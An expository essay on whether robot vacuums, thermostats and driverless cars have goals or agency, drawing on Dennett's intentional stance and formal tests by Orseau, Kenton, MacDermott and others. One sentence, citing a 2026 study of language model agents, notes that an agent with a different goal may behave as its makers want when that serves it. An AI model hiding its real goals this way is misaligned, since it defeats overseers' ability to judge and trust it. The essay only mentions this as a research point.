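The impression that a machine has a goal is weaker evidence the more often people get the same impression from machines without goals. Suppose that 90 of 100 viewers say a vacuum is searching for the exit when it is planning a way out, and 80 of 100 say so when it is bouncing at random. If both kinds of vacuum are equally common, the probability that a viewer with this impression is right is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, which is barely better than the 50% she would get by guessing. If only 10 of 100 viewers were fooled by the random vacuum, the probability would be 90%. Nobody seems to have measured these rates for vacuums, but 33 of 34 students saw living things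 in pieces of cardboard, so the rate of false impressions can be very high.

People can also fail to see intention in a machine that has a goal, at least in the modest sense of the word. They don't see it in a thermostat, because a thermostat doesn't move. A car that corrects for gusts of wind looks as if nothing is happening to it, and the better it corrects, the less there is to see, so people who judge by movement will tend to miss the steadiest controllers.

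Still, the impression is probably useful, or it would not be so common. Heider and Simmel thought that seeing movements as acts helps people cope with their surroundings, because it links a confusing series of changes to something that lasts, such as a character or a motive. One of the owners Sung studied threw away a shag rug because her Roomba kept "getting frustrated" with it. The robot's brushes were jamming and it felt no frustration, but she correctly predicted that the trouble would continue until the rug was gone. Theriault and Young (2014) connect the perception of agency with what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Such predictions can succeed regardless of what is going on inside the thing.

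Seeing intentions in machines can also mislead people. Some Roombas circle endlessly on one spot when dust clogs their sensors. An owner who attributes this to the robot's personality will leave it alone instead of cleaning it. The mistake is more dangerous with cars. A pedestrian who sees a car slow down and assumes it is waiting for her will usually be right. But some Waymos that slowed or stopped for school buses also looked as if they were waiting, and then drove on.

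## When a goal explains what a machine does

A pedestrian who crosses because she thinks a car is waiting for her predicts its next movement by attributing a goal to it. She can usually do this without knowing anything about its software. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a thing really has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it.

### Dennett's three stances

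Dennett first proposed this in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he calls stances:

- From the physical stance, we work from what the thing consists of and the laws of physics. An engineer can calculate from a battery's chemistry when a vacuum's motors will slow down.
- From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its makers intended. An owner who presses the dock button expects the vacuum to return to its dock, whatever is inside it.
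- From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

When a mapping vacuum drives back to where its dock used to be, we can describe it from the intentional stance as wanting to recharge and falsely believing that the dock is still there. This lets us predict its mistake without knowing anything about its route planner.

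Dennett uses the same language for a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. He first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, then argues that even this is too generous. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If we connected its controller to different parts, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" is little more than that something is too high or too low.

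Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to conclude that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, the controller could do fewer other jobs, and it becomes more natural to say that its internal states are about the warmth of this room. Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which real representation begins. By this standard, a bump-and-turn vacuum's running average of distances is close to the original thermostat, because the same calculation could be used in a toy boat. Software that distinguishes cyclists from parked vans and relates them to the lanes of a city would be useless for almost anything except driving there.

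### A goal for every movement

Dennett saw that his definition might include everything. During a lecture, he pointed out that we could treat the lectern as a fully rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it will not move.

People have argued online about the same problem, using the Roomba as their example. One side claimed that a Roomba maximises a utility function, a formula that scores each possible outcome or action, because some such function can describe any behaviour that a computer can reproduce. The other side asked to see the function for something simpler, such as a thermostat, and pointed out that you can always construct one by giving a score of 1 to whatever the machine does and 0 to everything else.

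We can fit a utility function to any behaviour by assigning the highest utility to whatever the machine does. If a vacuum hits a chair leg at 10:42 and turns 137 degrees to the left, then by this method it wanted to make exactly that turn at that time. If it had turned right, it would have wanted to turn right. A falling stone also maximises a utility function in this sense, so we learn nothing about a Roomba from the fact that some utility function fits it.

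The defender replied that a description can be true by definition and still be useful, because a system's goal shows where it is steering. Another participant made the better point that knowing a system's goal is useful when the system could do many different things. A thermostat has only two actions, so knowing its goal narrows them down very little. A car that passes 20 junctions with three exits each has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of turns, and its destination rules out nearly all of them.

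Dennett answers the lectern example in a similar way. We already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. Attributing a goal to something has to let us make predictions that we could not have made otherwise.

This answer seems to make having a goal depend on the observer, since a good engineer can predict a thermostat's behavior without mentioning a goal. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict people in the same way, from the movements of particles, and argues that they would still miss something real. They could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares, but they would not see that many different movements would have placed the same order. The vacuum's return to its dock has this kind of pattern, since many different sequences of wheel movements end there.

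An explanation in terms of goals is worth having when it groups together behaviours that a chemical explanation would treat as unrelated. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* recommends this defence over two others that Dennett sometimes seems to use. One is that we may talk about goals when we don't know the mechanism. The other is that we may describe a thing however we choose, which makes it too easy to attribute goals to thermostats.

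Dennett doesn't explain how to measure the advantage of describing something by its goal. Computer scientists have since proposed several ways to do so.

### Betting on an agent or a device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description of the same behaviour. A device description is a rule that links inputs to outputs, such as "if the bumper closes, reverse and turn". An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. They start with even odds between the two kinds and update them with Bayes' rule:

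odds = P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device).

Within each kind, simpler descriptions get more weight. In the ideal version of the method, a description L bits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. A utility function can fit any behavior by listing every action, but a long list gets very little weight. If a vacuum has eight possible directions for each turn, listing 50 turns takes 150 bits, so the utility function starts with a weight of 2^(−150).

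A simplified case shows how length and accuracy trade off. Suppose we have one agent description of a vacuum, "it is heading for the dock", and one device description, a table of rules. The agent description is 15 bits shorter. But it gives a probability of only 0.8 to each turn that the vacuum actually makes, while the device description gives 0.9. After n turns, the odds in favour of the agent description are

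2¹⁵ × (0.8 / 0.9)ⁿ.

| Turns observed | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32,768 to 1 for the agent description |
| 50 | About 90 to 1 for the agent description |
| 88 | About even |
| 100 | About 4 to 1 for the device description |
| 200 | About 520,000 to 1 for the device description |

Someone who watches the vacuum for five minutes and someone who watches it all week can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The shorter description is preferable when there is little evidence, but the more accurate one becomes preferable as evidence accumulates.

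Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it, but that still allowed about 3 × 10¹⁴ different sets of fixed rules.

| What the triangle did | Better description |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device |
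| Followed the walls | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have been enough | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device |

The figures for the straight run imply odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of the agent description. The odds are nearly 100,000 to 1 for the inefficient route, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would be unlikely to lead there.

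In another example, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description did better than an agent description with a single fixed goal, but worse than one that allowed the goal to change. If the goal could change at every step without penalty, an agent description would fit any path, and the triviality problem would return. Orseau and colleagues prevent this by making each change improbable, and more improbable the longer the path has lasted.

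When the movement was random, the method gave the device description a probability of 92%, but both descriptions predicted the steps slightly worse than giving each of the four directions an equal chance. The method only compares the descriptions it is given, so the 92% shows only that the device description fit better than the other one. This limit also weakens the result for wall following, since none of the four goals involved walls. Jones and Mass's vacuum passed Powers's disturbance test for its distance from the wall, and an agent description with that goal might have done better.

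A more general difficulty is that a device description can include a planner, as in "calculate the shortest route to the dock and take the next step". Such a description makes the same predictions as the agent description and is longer only by the length of the planning program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising descriptions that take a long time to compute, which would give those with a built-in planner a large penalty.

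They treat the thermostat as a borderline case between the two kinds, because "if the temperature is too low, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the chosen value". Their opposite example is the part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, that picks a move without searching ahead. It only reacts to the current position, so it would be on the lowest level of Russell and Norvig's ladder. But "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the network's numerical settings, so a purely reactive machine can have a goal by this test.

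Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask only whether the way a system changes is consistent with its having beliefs about its surroundings and acting optimally on them. This test removes the need to compare descriptions of the system, but it is also easier to satisfy, since even the doorstop can be interpreted as having one unchanging belief.

### Changing what an action does

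A goal doesn't explain why a rock of exactly the right size blocks a pipe. "It wants to stop the water" correctly predicts what the rock does in that pipe, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size and the water would flow past it.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* to argue against tests that consider only what a system actually does. They also object that Orseau and colleagues' method has little information to use if a system makes just one yes-or-no choice, because any description of that choice is already as short as it can be. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

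Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses only three times in four and slips the other way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice changes so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four. The two chances swap. A mouse that learns this over many trials will begin to choose left, which is good evidence that it had been choosing right for the sake of the cheese.

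A finished thermostat fails the same kind of test. Suppose a technician replaces its heater with a cooling unit. At 19.3 °C the thermostat switches the unit on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. Its policy doesn't change, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling unit, they would have made a thermostat that switched the unit on above 20.5 °C and off below 19.5 °C. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore pass the test together. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process.

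We can apply this test to a bump-and-turn vacuum whose wheels are wired in reverse, so the command to drive forward moves it backward. It backs into a wall, where it has no bumper, and keeps pushing. One of its escape routines may eventually turn it round, but none swaps the forward and reverse commands. A mapping vacuum could measure that the wall in front was getting farther away and correct its estimated position, but it would still drive away from the dock whenever it tried to approach it, unless its program could also revise what the motor commands do. Without that ability, both vacuums fail the test on their own. Each passes if we count its design team as part of the system, because the team would fix the fault if it found it during testing. A vacuum that began each run by trying its motors and measuring the results could pass on its own.

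A fleet of driverless cars makes the time scale important. Suppose that the cars used to edge forward at busy junctions because other drivers would then let them in. Local drivers learn that the cars always brake, and they stop giving way. If the software is fixed between releases, each car goes on edging forward to no effect. The engineers eventually notice the delays and revise the software, and the cars begin to wait for a gap or take another route. One car on one afternoon fails the test, but the fleet with its engineers passes over several months. (Waymo's revision after the school-bus violations isn't quite an example, because passing a bus had the same effects as before. The engineers had discovered a fault in the software.)

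If a machine passes the test only when its makers are included, the result doesn't show that the machine contributes anything to the agency. If a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together would pass, since he would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe. But the plumber would also have passed without the rock. With trained software, this process doesn't need a person at each step, because repeating the training in a different simulated world can automatically produce a different policy. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent in such a case, and generally not the finished program.

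The definition also doesn't settle what counts as a change of policy. When a mapping vacuum finds the hall door shut, it takes another route to the kitchen. If we treat the map as part of the policy, the policy has changed and the vacuum meets the definition. But we could also treat the map as information that the policy uses, in which case the policy is still to take the shortest route on the current map.

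### How well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, found a similar problem in the mouse example. Kenton and colleagues' procedure needs a causal diagram in which someone has marked certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues showed that the procedure finds an agent only when the diagram includes these variables, although the diagram without them describes essentially the same situation.

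They propose a score in place of a yes-or-no verdict. It measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a particular goal. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a utility function, for example 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success that a system could have, find the policy that achieves that level but is otherwise as random as possible. This includes clumsy agents as well as perfect ones and avoids any further assumptions about how they behave.
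3. Find the policy in this set that best predicts what the system does, and compare it with guessing.

For a single decision, the score is

average of ln q(action) − ln(1/k),

where q(action) is the probability that the best-fitting policy gives to the action the system takes, and k is the number of possible actions. MacDermott and colleagues call it maximum entropy goal-directedness.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it eight times in ten. The best-fitting policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that ignores it scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also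 scores 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its movements just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such cases could be given a negative score.

We can work out scores for a bump-and-turn vacuum too. Suppose it can turn in eight directions after a bump, and it picks at random from the four that lead away from the obstacle. A single patch of dirt is equally likely to be in any of those four directions, and the robot can't detect it.

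| Goal we attribute | Best prediction of the next turn | Score per bump |
|---|---|---|
| Getting away from the obstacle | 1/4 for each of the four directions that lead away | 0.69 |
| Going towards the dirt | 1/4 for the direction of the dirt, 3/28 for each of the others | 0.06 |

A vacuum that always turned towards the dirt would score 2.08 for the second goal, looking for dirt. The bump-and-turn vacuum scores slightly above zero, and only because turning away from the obstacle makes it somewhat more likely to head for the dirt. Its turns are therefore good evidence that it is avoiding obstacles but almost no evidence that it is looking for dirt.

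The score avoids the triviality problem if the utility function depends on outcomes, such as where the cheese ends up, and can't refer to the system's own actions. This rules out goals such as "turn 137 degrees at 10:42". MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system always scores zero for a goal that its actions can't influence, so a vacuum would score zero for a goal about tomorrow's weather, even if its turns happened to match the weather.

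The score was tested in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares, in which an agent had to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. One experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to several. An optimal agent's score fell from 37.8 for one square to 16.8 for three, then rose slightly to 18.9 for four. The proposed explanation is that more policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. Similarly, a vacuum that reaches just any wall gives us less reason to attribute a goal to it than one that reaches its dock.

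When a program searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its movements better. Similarly, a vacuum's owner might think it is trying to clean the house when it is trying to clean only the rooms closest to the dock.

The score still depends heavily on which outcome we choose. A machine with fixed responses gets the maximum score if we treat its own actions as the outcome, and a detailed enough record of a vacuum's path is nearly a record of its actions. A low score may mean only that nobody thought of the right goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of how much evidence certain variables provide about a system's goals. The score applies only to the conditions under which they observed the system.

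A later paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), tests how agents behave and analyses what the model represents internally. It gives two reasons why behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent's goal. An agent may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and an agent with a different goal may behave as its makers want when that is useful to it. The first problem also occurs in robot vacuums, since one with a slipping wheel may be heading for its dock and never arrive.

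Even when we can predict a system's behaviour perfectly, several combinations of beliefs and goals may still fit it, as with the cars that passed school buses. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) attribute to a system states that combine belief-like and desire-like features. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of the same person could sometimes be equally good, and he thinks there is then no further fact about which beliefs and desires the person has.

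### Four choices behind the word "agent"

All these tests require somebody to choose something in advance, whether a language for descriptions, the variables in a diagram or the outcome that matters. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can avoid this. They start from four conditions for agency, taken largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and others, and argue that each depends on a choice. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

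Individuality requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues take an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The boundary of a learning program could enclose the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the choice changes some of the quantities researchers use to describe the agent. A driverless car might or might not include the remote staff who answer its queries. Abel and colleagues admit that this condition may seem different from the others, because choosing a boundary can simply mean choosing which system to talk about. They think their argument would hold without this condition.

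The second condition is that the system must be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball moves only because of the ball. Abel and colleagues argue that whether we identify a system as the source depends on which variables we include in our causal account, and Kenton and colleagues say the same about their own method. If our account of a vacuum includes only the chair leg and the turn, the chair leg causes the turn. If it also includes the program, the vacuum can count as the source, because with a different program the same contact could have led to a different movement.

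Normativity means having a goal or standard that guides what the system does. The triviality objection is that we can attribute such a goal to almost anything. Abel and colleagues point out that we could credit a broken thermostat, stuck at 20°, with the goal of setting the room to 20°, or a rock with the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite a result from research on inferring goals from behaviour: a utility function that scores every outcome zero is consistent with anything a system does, because no action is worse than any other. To rule out such goals, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or goals that help us predict what the system does, and we can't work out which principle to use from the behaviour alone.

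A system is adaptive only if its inputs change its behaviour in the right way. A vacuum that always turns left when it hits something is adaptive if any change of movement counts, but not if the rule itself has to change, because the same input always produces the same output. The mapping vacuum at the shut door is a similar case.

Abel and colleagues argue philosophically for these claims and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. Their examples show convincingly that some systems qualify as agents under one choice of frame but not under another. Deciding whether a vacuum is an agent depends more on how often this happens among sensible choices, which the examples don't establish.

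### Whether frame-dependence makes agency arbitrary

The tests in this section are themselves frames in this sense, and they conflict. Nobody seems to have run them on real vacuums and cars, but we can estimate the results from how the machines work.

| Machine and goal | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, a steady temperature | Too close to call | Not an agent without its designers | Above zero |
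| Bump-and-turn vacuum, a clean floor | Probably a device | Not an agent without its designers | Close to zero |
| Mapping vacuum, reaching the dock | Probably an agent | Fails with reversed wheels; may pass with a shut door | High |
| Driverless car, reaching the destination | Probably an agent | Fails for many changes between releases; may pass with a closed road | High |

One response is that agency is therefore arbitrary. Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary, and they say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. If there are none, an engineer who calls the thermostat an agent and an owner who denies it have only chosen different frames. Whether the thermostat is an agent would depend on the chosen frame, just as whether it is on the left depends on where the viewer stands.

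The opposite response is that something can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A car travelling at 17 mph relative to the road is stationary relative to its passenger. Its speed is a matter of fact once we specify the frame, and someone who wants to know whether the car can stop in time has a good reason to choose the road. Dennett similarly argues that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds in predicting a machine's behaviour is an objective fact.

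This also suggests choosing the frame that suits the problem. A pedestrian needs to predict the next few seconds, so she should draw the boundary around the car and ask which goal best predicts its movements. An investigator who wants to prevent the next accident should include the engineers, because they can change the software and the car mostly can't. The two may disagree about whether the car is an agent because they are using different frames.

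The comparison with speed is limited because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and so far there are none for agency. The second response is still more convincing, because it needs only some choices to be better than others for a given purpose. Some conclusions also hold across most of the frames that anyone has a reason to use. A stone rolling down a hill hardly ever counts as an agent, while a mapping vacuum returning to its dock usually does if we treat its map as part of it. The thermostat is the hard case because a small change in the test can reverse the result.

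## Whether the goals belong to the machine

A mapping vacuum on its way back to the dock counts as an agent by most tests of how well a goal explains behaviour. Someone could accept all those results and still object that the goal isn't the vacuum's. The manufacturer wanted a robot that recharges itself, the owner wants a clean floor, and the vacuum has no stake in either. We can set out the objection as an argument:

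1. An agent pursues goals of its own.
2. A goal is a system's own only if success or failure matters to the system.
3. Nothing matters to a vacuum or a car. Their goals are their makers' goals.
4. So vacuums and cars are not agents.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks a car is an agent has to reject at least one of them. Whether the premises are plausible depends on what "matters" means. It could mean that the system feels good or bad about the outcome, but then the argument depends on whether the machine is conscious, and a bacterium would probably not be an agent either. It could also mean that the system's continued existence depends on the outcome, which doesn't require feelings.

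### Norms that come from staying alive

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give the second reading its most detailed defence in *Defining Agency* (2009). They belong to the enactivist school, which explains minds by starting from how living things keep themselves going. They first describe an agent roughly as a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to certain goals or norms. They draw three conditions from this description, which Abel and colleagues later adapted.

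To count as an individual, a system has to distinguish itself from its surroundings without relying on an observer to choose the boundary. A table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because of our interests. Barandiaran and colleagues take a similar view of robots, whose parts are mechanically connected but which count as single systems because people have a use for them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

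The system must also be the source of what it does. How much of the energy it supplies is a poor measure of this, because a gull gliding down to a fish supplies little of the energy but is still the source of its movement. Comparing movements doesn't settle it either, because someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air almost exactly like someone who falls. The difference is that the diver used her muscles to start the fall. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that the system sometimes changes the conditions under which it interacts with its environment.

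Normativity requires that the system succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A planet doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease starts in her own body, but it isn't an action, because no norm of hers guides it.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
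| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A bacterium has norms because it is always at risk of falling apart. Its chemical reactions produce the membrane that holds them together, and without the membrane the reactions would stop. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the bacterium, whatever an observer thinks.

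### A bacterium and a docking vacuum

The bacterium *E. coli* swims straight for a moment, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. As Barandiaran and colleagues point out, it has no access to its position in space. It registers only whether the concentration of sugar is rising or falling, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising.

A bacterium can climb a sugar gradient without choosing a direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it can swim only up or down the gradient, at 20 micrometres a second. It swims for two seconds at a time when the concentration is rising and for one second when it is falling. If half of its runs go each way, an average pair of runs takes it 40 micrometres up and 20 down, a net gain of 20 micrometres every three seconds.

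A mapping vacuum navigates far better than a bacterium, so steering well can't be what makes the bacterium an agent. The vacuum even seems to have a need of its own. When its charge drops to 15%, it stops cleaning and goes to recharge, rather like a hungry animal going to find food. Why isn't this self-maintenance?

If a vacuum fails to dock, it stops in the hall, but its shell, wheels and motors stay as they were. If somebody carries it to the dock a month later, it will probably work again. An *E. coli* bacterium that never finds more food falls apart, because it needs energy to replace its own components as they break down. The vacuum makes none of its parts, and a worn brush stays worn until the owner replaces it. Nothing about the robot's organization makes 15% the right threshold. An engineer presumably picked that number so that the robot would reach the dock from most rooms. Barandiaran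 and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside.

Their formal definition is harder to apply, because it doesn't mention metabolism. It describes a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down on its own. The system must also adjust how it interacts with its environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. The vacuum's driving and charging seem to fit. It can't drive for long without charging, it can't charge without driving to the dock, and it heads there when its charge is low.

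Their reply, in a footnote, is to rule out regulation by a subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system. They treat such a subsystem as an outside constraint. A line of code that compares the battery's charge with a fixed threshold of 15% fits that description. But a vacuum could learn its own threshold by recording how much charge each trip home uses as its battery ages. To exclude that robot, enactivists would need a further condition, perhaps that the program must depend on the loop it regulates, as a bacterium's genes depend on the cell that copies them.

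The footnote may also exclude too much. Animals have reflexes that work independently of the rest of the body, and Barandiaran and colleagues list the status of such reflexes as an open question. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, because its receptors respond to them. This doesn't refute Barandiaran and colleagues, since the bacterium in their table is one whose swimming depends on its metabolism, but it does mean that a living thing's movements don't always serve self-maintenance.

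People have goals that go against their own survival, as hunger strikers do. Barandiaran and colleagues can allow for this because they think norms can also come from other self-sustaining patterns, such as habits and ways of life. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. But if habits can be a source of norms, a machine might have norms of its own without a metabolism. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. Their argument counts against the vacuums and cars on sale now having goals of their own, since these have nothing like a self-sustaining set of habits, but it leaves open whether someone could build a robot that did.

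Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that AI systems already meet all three conditions. An AI system has to distinguish itself from its environment to interact with it, it uses computing resources to act, and it pursues the goal its programmers gave it. The last point doesn't answer Barandiaran and colleagues, because they exclude goals that programmers gave the system. Longin has shown only that AI systems meet a looser set of conditions.

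### Goals that come from elsewhere

Daniel Dennett questions whether our own goals are any different from a machine's. He imagines someone who wants to stay frozen until the 25th century and builds a robot to carry the freezer around, find energy and avoid danger. The builder can't foresee every situation, so the robot has to make its own plans, though its goals derive from the builder's. Dennett argues that we are in the same position, because natural selection shaped our goals in ways that helped our ancestors' genes to survive. If the robot's goals aren't its own because they came from its builder, then our goals aren't our own either.

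A robot vacuum's goal comes from its manufacturer's intentions, but that isn't enough to show that the goal doesn't belong to the vacuum. Evolution, which gave humans their basic goals, has no intentions, but people also take over goals from other people. A pianist may have started because her mother insisted, and after 20 years of playing it would be odd to say that the goal is still her mother's.

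This weakens the claim that the machines' goals are their makers' goals, but it has little effect on the enactivist version of the argument, which depends on how a system keeps itself going now. A bacterium that chemists had assembled from scratch would meet its standard. A vacuum that could sit undamaged with a flat battery would fail, even if it had evolved. Anyone defending the vacuum's agency against enactivists has to argue that it doesn't need a stake in the outcome.

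The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit take that position. They hold that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that motivate it by specifying how things should be, and the capacity to act to make things that way. Their example is a small robot that sets fallen objects upright on a table top. It scans the objects, and when it finds a bottle on its side, it moves to the bottle and lifts it upright. It must do this for objects of various shapes and sizes, at different distances and in different directions. Under these requirements, the robot can count as an agent whether or not it benefits from the bottles being upright.

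A mapping vacuum meets these conditions because it stores a floor plan and a list of rooms to clean, and drives accordingly. So does a driverless car. A bump-and-turn vacuum has almost nothing that represents the room. The thermostat is again hard to classify, because it has a reading and a set point but deals with only one kind of variation.

How strict the test is depends on what counts as representing. Some accounts require only the right pattern of behaviour, while others, Shea explains in *Representation and Agency*, require real internal representations. He argues that the stricter accounts should also require some unity of purpose. The mapping vacuum could plausibly meet this requirement too, because the same stored map guides its cleaning, docking and detours.

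### Acting for reasons

Many philosophers would set a higher standard for agency than either List and Pettit or the enactivists. The standard conception, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, is that agency is the capacity for intentional action. The standard theory explains such action by the agent's mental states. Donald Davidson gave the best-known version of this theory. For example, a woman raises her arm because she wants a taxi and believes that raising her arm will get her one. If a cramp makes her arm jerk up, she hasn't acted, even if a taxi stops.

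The belief and the desire must also cause the movement in the right way. Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it, and this thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. He had a reason to let go, but he didn't let go for that reason. Similarly, suppose a car's planner calculates that braking would be best, and the calculation overheats the computer, which triggers an emergency stop. The car brakes, but not because of the calculation's result.

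Ordinarily, the planner's result controls the brakes, so whether the car acts for reasons depends mainly on whether its stored estimates and scores amount to beliefs and desires. Longin argues that on Davidson's theory they don't, because intentional states would have to emerge from the system itself, and current systems get theirs from developers. Dennett's question about where our own goals came from also applies here.

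The demand for reasons also excludes young infants and most animals. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) points out that starting from human intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of more elementary forms. She therefore also considers the minimal conditions simpler behaviour must meet to count as genuine agency.

Tyler Burge suggested one such condition in his account of what he calls primitive agency. Some organisms that have no beliefs, and perhaps no perception, still act, because the movement belongs to the whole organism. A single-celled creature acts when it swims away from an irritant, but not when it digests food. By analogy, driving around a chair leg would be the vacuum's own action, since it coordinates the bumper, the program and both wheels, while the extra current in a jammed brush motor would not. But Burge was writing about organisms, and coordination alone doesn't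 show that where the vacuum goes matters to it.

### Agency in degrees

Several writers have stopped looking for a single dividing line. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes a system's agency by its position on five dimensions. We can score the car and the two kinds of vacuum on each dimension, as long as we treat the scores as rough judgements.

| Dimension | What raises the score | Bump-and-turn vacuum | Mapping vacuum | Driverless car |
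|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Goals help to predict it; at a higher level, it weighs the value of outcomes | Minimal | Fairly high when choosing routes | Fairly high when choosing routes |
| Autonomy | It starts acting by itself; at a higher level, it learns and develops new goals | Minimal at best | Minimal; it learns floor plans | Somewhat higher, through training; no new goals |
| Efficacy | It affects the world without human help | High | High | Low or high, depending on how remote assistance counts |
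| Planning | It learns which steps lead to later results, and plans further ahead | None | Minimal | Moderate |
| Intentionality | It has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | None | Perhaps simple beliefs, no reflection | Perhaps simple beliefs, no known reflection |

The autonomy scores depend on what counts as starting by itself. Dung contrasts animals with tools such as a television, which does nothing until someone switches it on. A vacuum that waits for its owner to press a button resembles the television, but it then works for an hour without further instructions. If it runs on a schedule, it starts with nobody present, though the owner set the schedule. Similarly, the car's training could count either as the car's own learning or as part of the engineers' design.

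Dung adopts Newen and Starzak's account of belief. The system's information must be separate enough from its motives to combine with different ones, it must have some structure, and it must change in response to new evidence. A mapping vacuum comes close. It uses the same map to clean the kitchen and to find the dock, the map has distinct places on it, and the robot updates it when it finds a door shut. But the robot can't consider whether finishing the kitchen is a good enough reason to let its battery run down, and intentional agency in Dung's sense involves reflecting on reasons like this.

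Dung gives a low efficacy score to a system that controls its environment while a person supervises and assists it, and a high score to one that succeeds without help or monitoring. A driverless car that remote staff monitor and assist could therefore score lower on efficacy than a robot vacuum that runs unattended.

By Dung's rule, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. So the mapping vacuum has more agency than the bump-and-turn vacuum. But if remote assistance lowers the car's efficacy, neither the car nor the mapping vacuum ranks above the other.

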